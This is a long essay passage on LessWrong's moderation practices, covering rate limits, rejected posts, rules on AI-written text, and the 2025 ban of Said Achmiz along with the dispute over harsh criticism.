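Gerald Monroe, a frequent commenter who argued against pausing AI development, made the best-known complaint in April 2024. LessWrong's *LW Moderation* page lists his post with 83 comments and now shows its author as deleted. By his account, the moderators limited how often he could post, then banned him for three months, then limited him again, each time without a warning. He asked for examples of what he had done wrong and received none. He accused the team of inventing rules after the fact and thought some of the most capable people it had restricted held mainstream views on AI.

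In the 2024 trial, only downvotes from users above 1,000 karma could get someone flagged. If those users share a view of AI, they can downvote a dissenter without coordinating, and each may sincerely believe the comment was poor. Another user who had left over a rate limit said that new advances were impossible on a site where people had to accept a body of supposed knowledge before taking part. He predicted that such forums would die, reversing Yudkowsky's argument about why forums die.

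Limits may also change how people write. One restricted user reviewed his comments and concluded that the popular ones were criticisms "flavored with a wee bit of condescension". Someone else checked and found that his unpopular comments were just as critical, so he may have been wrong about the cause. But a user who believes that condescension makes comments popular has a reason to be more condescending, which Habryka wants to see less of.

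Newcomers have complained too. One wrote on the EA Forum that moderators had rejected their post proposing a way to measure AI alignment, first as too simple and then, after a rewrite, as too complicated. A moderator then reportedly declined to read it closely and said no version was likely to succeed as a first post. The newcomer said they were banned after putting the idea in an open discussion thread. A reader on the EA Forum also found the post very hard to follow, which helps explain the rejection but not the wasted effort of rewriting it.

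Monroe supplied some of the best evidence against the claim of political bias. He went through the list of restricted users expecting to find that the moderators, whom he considered "doomers", had removed people with other views. Instead he found plenty of doomers on the list, and labelled at least four of them that way. This makes a simple purge of AI optimists unlikely, but to rule out bias one would need to know how many people on each side had written comments of similar quality.

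Habryka also disputed that Monroe had received no warning. He quoted messages from the team, including one in which they told Monroe that "the rate limit is your warning" and that his typical comments weren't good enough. Monroe answered that this was a form letter. It seems to have been a clear warning, but it didn't identify any comment he could have learned from. In 2023 another user had asked the moderators to go easier on him because few people on the site argued his position. A moderator replied that the argument was welcome, but preferably not under every technical post.

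The team's most useful reply was to open a public list of rejected submissions in May 2023, usually with a reason for each, so that people could check its work. It described the list in *[New] Rejected Content Section*. Bloom knew he would make mistakes, either by letting poor posts swamp the site or by turning away good writers. He thought the right balance depended on how many people were arriving, and hoped that readers would go through the rejections and point out bad ones. A critic could count how many of a few hundred submissions were rejected only because of the author's opinion, which would be better evidence than the anecdotes on either side.

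Rejecting a newcomer's posts can also be kinder than letting them through to downvotes and harsh comments. One newcomer who had received both wrote that a plain refusal would have hurt less. Another user recalled being told in 2009 that his comments were bad and that he should study the Sequences. He did, and was glad of it overall, but thought it had made him "a bit less kind" to people very different from himself.

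### Text written by AI

Since then the moderators have had to deal with a flood of writing by large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Arnold reported in *Raemon's Shortform*, his running series of short notes, that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent" process they had discovered in conversation with a chatbot. Most of these posts looked AI-written too. He suspected that chatbots were recommending LessWrong as the place to publish them. One user counted 507 posts accepted by the site in February 2026, or about 18 a day, so these submissions may at times have been nearly as numerous as all the posts the site published.

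In 2025 the team set out its first rules in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*. First-time writers could not use any AI text. Established users could use a model's help if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words, vouched for the result and avoided the usual chatbot style. An AI agent, meaning a system that acts on its own, normally needed a human co-author. It could post alone only if it had little-known information and good reason to think that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

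In March 2026 the moderators admitted that they had enforced the style rule fairly consistently on newcomers but "very inconsistently" on everyone else. Their new policy, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, lets authors include AI text in a block that names the model. Text that a model has heavily edited counts as AI text, but text that it has only lightly corrected or helped research does not. Software now rejects posts with too much unlabelled AI writing, including those by established users. The team wants readers to be able to ask an author why they believe a sentence without being told that the author didn't write it.

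Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, thought the rule would force him to label several of his most widely read posts as AI-written, because he often dictates a rough draft, has a model tidy it and then edits the result. Habryka told him that tidying up dictation was fine and that none of those posts set off his own "slop-detector". The detection software had also scored them at zero. Another user objected that the written rule did seem to cover Nanda's method, and that the real standard was apparently whether the software or Habryka's own judgment flagged a post. Nanda could settle the question by asking, but a newcomer who works the same way is more likely to learn how the rule is applied by having a post rejected.

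Someone else argued that the labels would discourage people from using AI to do alignment research, because they would have to produce good work and then persuade readers to look past the label. A moderator replied that models of the time couldn't do such research without an expert, and that if this changed, the team would have to rethink a lot anyway. Models have improved a lot since then, so this part of the policy may soon be out of date.

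The EA Forum requires authors to disclose AI use and makes low-quality posts less visible, but it relies more on readers to decide what to read. One daily reader complained of wanting to leave because the titles of the AI-written posts were so tiring. On LessWrong, a new member who had gone through the rejected posts to learn the rules wrote in *A Letter to the Editor* of being surprised at how many the moderators had turned down as AI-written.

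### The Alignment Forum as a second filter

Someone who gets through all this can comment on alignment research on LessWrong, but can't necessarily post to the Alignment Forum. The Forum's administrators watch both sites and promote some LessWrong posts and comments to the Forum. If they keep promoting a person's work, they may offer that person full membership.

One LessWrong user called this a "waiting-and-hoping game" because it wasn't clear what to do if the administrators overlooked something good. The same user suggested giving new contributors a separate channel on the Alignment Forum, where they could address researchers directly without mixing their posts with those of members. Under the existing arrangement, a mistaken rejection on LessWrong also makes it harder for a newcomer to join the Alignment Forum, since its administrators look for new members among people who already contribute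 to LessWrong.

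## The ban of Said Achmiz and the dispute over harsh criticism

The case of Said Achmiz shows how the moderators treat an experienced critic, whom the filters for newcomers rarely stop. Habryka banned him for three years in August 2025. By then Achmiz had written over 4,500 comments and received about 17,000 karma. He also worked on GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, and on an online edition of the Sequences. In 2023 Ben Pace, one of the moderators, credited him with doing more to keep LessWrong alive than anyone outside Lightcone and Yudkowsky's institute.

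Achmiz often asked authors for a definition or an example, and kept asking if the answer didn't satisfy him. Davis describes emailing him about a confusing passage built around an analogy Davis was fond of. Achmiz kept pointing out where the analogy failed until Davis cut it, which made the passage duller but clearer. Habryka says he spent about a hundred hours almost every year trying to change how Achmiz commented. Because of that effort, the case should be a good test of whether moderators can regulate a critic's manner without suppressing the criticism.

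### Eight years of warnings

Habryka gives the history in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*. In 2017 Elizabeth van Nostrand, a moderator, told Achmiz to change his behaviour or face a ban. He answered that commenting would not be worth the effort if he had to take so much care over tone. He didn't change, and the team didn't ban him. In 2018 the moderators gave him an official warning and threatened to suspend him for a month if he again drew an author into a long exchange by demanding explanations without making a similar effort himself. They told him there was a place for the culture he wanted, but that it wasn't LessWrong.

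In 2023 Achmiz clashed with Duncan Sabien, a popular author who had written his own guide to good discussion. Arnold suspended both men until they reached an agreement with the team, and wrote in *Moderation notes re recent Said Duncan threads* that the two were among the most complained-about users since the relaunch. The discussion ran to 560 comments and ended with Achmiz limited to three comments per post per week for three months.

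### Author moderation and the archipelago

The final dispute was about author moderation. Since 2018, authors with at least 50 karma have been able to ban a user from commenting on their personal blog posts, and authors with 2,000 karma can do so on front-page posts. The team hoped this would turn LessWrong into an "archipelago", a term from Scott Alexander, who imagined people with incompatible ideas of a good society settling on separate islands. Some authors could protect half-formed ideas from harsh criticism while others invited it, all on the same site.

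Arnold defended the arrangement in 2023. He wanted authors to enjoy the site, and he thought a commenter one author can't stand might suit another. A blocked critic could still write a separate post. But Arnold saw a problem with blocking critics from posts that try to set standards for everyone. Sabien had called his guide the "basics" of rationalist discussion while blocking Davis from commenting on his posts, and later published an essay plainly aimed at Achmiz, who couldn't reply beneath it. Arnold leaned towards requiring authors to let anyone comment on such posts.

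In the summer of 2025 an author banned Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Achmiz responded on his own page of short notes, where, by Habryka's account, he and others called the author a coward. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing member, then went back to the 2018 announcement of author moderation and argued that authors shouldn't have this power at all. Another 61,000 words of argument followed. Achmiz objects that authors can use the feature to suppress their critics. Davis supports the feature but agrees that it discourages criticism.

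Habryka thought Achmiz was again trying to punish authors for using their moderation tools, which Habryka says the team had told Achmiz to stop doing in 2023. Achmiz denies ever calling for anyone to be censured and says he only argued for his opinion. Habryka banned him the following month, but let him answer questions in one thread for two weeks. Habryka trusted Achmiz to stay away, so he didn't switch on the software block.

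### How a short question wears an author down

Habryka's main example is from 2018, when Benjamin Hoffman published an essay on teaching that used yeast as an example. Hoffman complained that school lessons have no connection to ordinary life and that they don't resemble the skills people use in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz quoted the two complaints together and added only "Hm." He meant that adventure fiction is a poor guide to practical skill.

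According to Habryka, such threads tend to go like this:

1. The critic implies that the author has done something wrong, or asks a question that will make the author look negligent if it goes unanswered.
2. The author writes a long explanation.
3. The critic dismisses it as confused or inadequate, and the author tries again.
4. Somebody asks what standard the critic is applying, and the critic denies passing judgement on anyone.
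5. The author gives up, believes that many people on LessWrong hate them, and probably doesn't post again.

Habryka guesses that a good answer takes five times as long to write as the criticism, which would explain why the author tires first. At that rate, an author would spend two and a half hours answering three comments that took the critic ten minutes each. The critic can also leave at any point without anyone minding, but an author who stops replying seems to have no answer.

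Habryka thinks voting makes this worse because fewer people vote at each deeper level of a thread. About three replies down, he thinks, nearly all the votes come from moderators and a handful of very active users who take a strong interest in Achmiz. An author whose replies keep losing points may think the whole site disapproves. Habryka doesn't look at individual votes and says he isn't confident about this. Achmiz made much the same complaint when he blamed two moderators, whose votes were worth ten points each, for the low score of one of his comments about the ban.

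Habryka says authors can't easily ignore the critic, because readers take each question as something the author is obliged to answer, and most readers will never see a moderator's statement that there is no such obligation. He quotes Achmiz as saying in 2020 that readers should assume an author who doesn't answer a simple request for clarification is ignorant.

Davis replies, in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, that Achmiz qualified this the same day, saying that someone else could answer or that the author could address the question in later work. In 2023 Achmiz also told people to downvote and ignore any comment they thought useless, including his. Habryka linked to the 2020 clarification only in a footnote, so his readers probably came away with too harsh an impression. But Achmiz still holds that readers are right to think less of authors who habitually leave good questions unanswered,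 which is the pressure Habryka was describing.

Habryka's account of the Hoffman thread is also unfair in one respect. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, Achmiz did little intellectual work in the rest of the thread. Achmiz counted more than a dozen further comments of his own there, totaling almost 6,000 words, and Davis found that Habryka had called one of them "a great comment" at the time. Achmiz was not being lazy, though 6,000 words of objections could also exhaust an author.

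One reader of Davis's critique thought the two sides had different kinds of correction in mind. It helps to tell a mathematician that a sum should start at 1 instead of 0, even if the proof survives, but it doesn't help to tell someone who says they need to fill the car with gas that they mean the tank. This reader thought "Hm." was closer to the second kind. Another reader suggested that Achmiz could have asked whether the argument fails once we notice that the stories are fiction, and what he was missing. That would have made the same objection without most of the contempt. So at least in this instance, a moderator could have objected to the manner of the criticism without objecting to its content.

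### What a heavy penalty does to honest critics

Habryka's rule that penalties should rise as offences get harder to catch quickly leads to large penalties. If a veiled insult gives someone 10 points of satisfaction and moderators catch one in ten, the penalty must exceed 100 to deter it. If they caught half the insults, a penalty above 20 would be enough.

Suppose that asking an honest question is worth 1 point to the person who asks, and that a moderator has a 2% chance of mistaking it for a veiled insult. With a penalty of 100 points, the expected loss is 2 points, so a sensible person keeps quiet. With a penalty of 20 points, the expected loss is 0.4 points, so the question is worth asking. The heavier penalty therefore deters some of the critics the forum wants to keep.

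A commenter under *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* raised this problem of false positives. Habryka agreed that his calculation had left it out and that it mattered a lot for misconduct of this kind.

Habryka's guideline about what readers infer from a comment should prevent some of these mistakes, since it doesn't hold a commenter responsible just because one reader misunderstood. He admits that whole groups, including his own, sometimes pretend to misunderstand a person, and says moderators have to allow for that. It is hard to see how moderators who belong to the group could do so reliably.

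### Could authors have dealt with him themselves?

Davis argues that the ban was unnecessary because authors could already keep Achmiz away from their posts, and eight had done so. He thinks a critic banned from an author's posts should still be free to complain elsewhere on the site, just as someone you block on Twitter can tell everyone else that you were wrong to block them.

One commenter found it disingenuous to recommend author bans while Achmiz and his defenders made it socially unpleasant for authors to use them. Davis answered that he had never wanted bans to be without social consequences, since that would mean forbidding banned users to discuss their bans. Habryka wants authors to be able to exclude a critic without facing a campaign about it, but Davis thinks they are entitled only to control what appears under their own posts.

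Another commenter, who has run CFAR, liked having Achmiz on the site and would have kept him, but accepted the moderators' right to decide. She suggested that authors might not realise they wanted to ban him until he had taken up a lot of their time. The team could have barred him from everyone's posts by default and let individual authors invite him back. Achmiz proposed other remedies, including a proper "ignore" function, separate areas with different standards of rigour, and explicit rules against particular kinds of comment. Habryka answered that his announcement did contain explicit rules, though he expected Achmiz to think they were bad.

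Davis also says the team should have tried harder to tell authors about the feature, and one user commented on his critique that he hadn't known it existed. Habryka says the moderators had encouraged authors to use it. Either way, a default exclusion would have been much milder than a three-year ban, and it would have tested whether Achmiz's presence in other people's threads was the problem.

### Are probing questions a cost?

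Davis accepts that asking a question is easier than answering it but doesn't see why that matters, since checking a claim is often easier than producing one. An honest author gains if a question exposes a mistake, and readers can vote down foolish questions. A thorough answer also usually earns more karma than the question did, so the author is rewarded with status for the extra work.

This is a good reply where many people vote, but a weaker one deep in a thread if Habryka is right about who votes there. It also assumes that authors have time to answer every reasonable question. An author could agree that each of ten questions was worth asking and still prefer to spend the week writing something else.

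Habryka had compared Achmiz to someone who interrupts a mathematics seminar with questions that are easy to answer. Achmiz invited people to test the comparison by going through all his requests for examples and counting how often anyone readily supplied some. If they seldom did, he said, the comparison fails. The count would be useful but couldn't settle the matter alone, because an author who doesn't answer may have no examples or may have run out of patience.

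### Veiled and open contempt

Davis thinks passive aggression can't be the moderators' real complaint. Habryka said he could handle disdain if people expressed it openly, and in June 2025 he said that LessWrong had no norm against expressing negative feelings and judgements. A month later Davis wrote that the team shouldn't pander to "pathetic cry-bullying", and Habryka warned him that such language would get him banned in other threads. Davis concludes that if moderators punish both veiled and open contempt, the offence must be having a low opinion of the wrong people.

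He adds that the veiled version is often kinder. When an author mentioned some awful real-world cases, Achmiz asked to hear about them. He may have suspected there were none, but an open accusation of bluffing would have been ruder, and the author might have had plenty of them.

Habryka has said that a forum's culture depends largely on what its members are rude about, and that steering this is part of his job. He thereby concedes a fair amount to Davis, since it means the moderators care about the target as well as the tone. But they tolerate more open contempt than Davis's argument implies. Davis declared "extreme disdain and disrespect" for the entire moderation team in a critique he published on LessWrong, where Matthew Graves answered it at length. One commenter called the 18,000-word critique a good example of the open aggression the site permits, and added that few people have the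 skill or time to meet that standard.

### Which authors did he drive away?

Habryka wrote that many top authors had named Achmiz as one of their main reasons for not posting or commenting. In June 2025 he had listed Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jacob Falkovich, Elizabeth van Nostrand, himself and "dozens of others", and Davis set out to check the list.

Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz. He had heard that Achmiz was confrontational but couldn't remember any experience of his own. Habryka said that the name had come up when he and Alexander discussed LessWrong's comment sections, probably around 2019, and that Alexander had presumably forgotten. When Davis asked again in May 2026, Alexander said he didn't remember and basically trusted Habryka.

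Falkovich wrote in 2018 that his negative impression of Achmiz "flipped entirely to become positive" once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka called this case complicated and said he had discussed it with Falkovich, possibly before that comment. Yudkowsky didn't answer Davis's email. Since van Nostrand and Habryka are both moderators, Davis's check found no independent support for any of the five names.

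Other people did have complaints about Achmiz. Sabien had kept an essay off LessWrong because of him. In 2023 Arnold recalled complaints from seven high-karma users outside the team, one of whom gave Achmiz as the reason for leaving. Two of the critics Davis quotes nevertheless preferred author bans to a site-wide ban, and one of them, Lukas Gloor, said a year later that he had liked several of Achmiz's comments. The evidence shows that Achmiz put off some good contributors, but it doesn't support the claim that he put off "many top authors", a phrase that turned out to mean people Habryka considered among the 50 or 100 best contributors.

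Habryka says none of this decided the matter. He had seen enough of Achmiz's comments himself that he would have banned him even if no prominent author had complained. Davis finds this odd, because if Achmiz was doing as much harm as Habryka believed, authors should have been complaining, so whether they did is a test of that belief. Davis is right, and setting the complaints aside leaves the decision resting mainly on Habryka's own reading of the threads.

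In September 2025 a user called Sting published a post titled "Which top authors did Said Achmiz drive away?" Habryka unlisted it and moved it to the comments under his announcement. The post had 48 karma from 19 votes. Habryka said he had spent more than 60 hours on the announcement to avoid endless rearguing, and that a series of new posts would take him another hundred. He called moving discussions fairly routine. Davis searched 80 unlisted posts and found no other case in which moderators had hidden an established user's personal post against the author's wishes.

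A moderator's time is limited, but Habryka acknowledged that he didn't have to answer every post. Unlisting this one made a fair question about his evidence harder to find. Of everything in the record, the unlisting comes closest to plain suppression of criticism, even though the text remained available and Davis later published a far harsher post.

### The price of discouragement

Graves, who was "sad but weakly supportive" of the ban, defended it with the example of the Royal Society, the scientific academy founded in London in 1660. By his account, its members wanted to understand the world but also thought hard about manners, because they needed people to keep attending meetings and supplying data. They sometimes put courtesy ahead of other values, though it was not their highest. Graves said he was relying largely on one historian and that his argument would be weaker if the historian's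 work proved wrong.

Davis had thought the Society succeeded because of the experimental method. Its motto means "take nobody's word for it." Graves replied that nobody can check everything personally, so scientists also need ways of deciding whom to trust. The commenter who had run CFAR offered a reading that partly reconciles the two views. As she understood the early sources, the Society made criticism easier by developing an etiquette that let gentlemen test each other's claims without provoking a duel. A member would report that his own attempt had given a different result, without calling anyone a liar. Achmiz rejects the idea that his way of commenting differs from the Society's.

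Graves thinks the dispute is about how much weight to give the downsides of criticism. In his view, the moderators take into account some downsides, such as an author's discouragement, that Achmiz and Davis treat as if they had no weight. Davis says the weight needn't be literally zero. He wants a culture that trains people to bear criticism, and he suspects that talk of weighing these downsides gives people an excuse not to try.

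Banning a critic has a downside too. Wei Dai pointed out that criticism is thankless work. If a critic is right, everyone forgets both the bad post and the rebuttal, and if the critic is wrong, the embarrassing comment stays up under a popular post. Critics therefore often can't justify writing more than a quick question, and he expected that discouraging such questions would reduce criticism rather than improve it. Habryka disagreed, saying that he and other frequent critics comment more when they don't have to deal with threads like the ones he had described.

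The evidence about who is right is so far only anecdotal. One user says he comments more now that Achmiz can't make him regret it. Another announced he was quitting in protest. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, says LessWrong has become less useful to her over the past year, though she doesn't know how much the ban contributed. A commenter on Davis's critique described having unusual ideas about language models and putting off a post that might get them properly tested. The commenter expects silence and thinks, "but Said got banned". Habryka replied that Achmiz had basically never commented on anything close to AI. The ban therefore removed few objections to alignment research directly, and its effect on that debate depends mostly on whether other critics now hold back.
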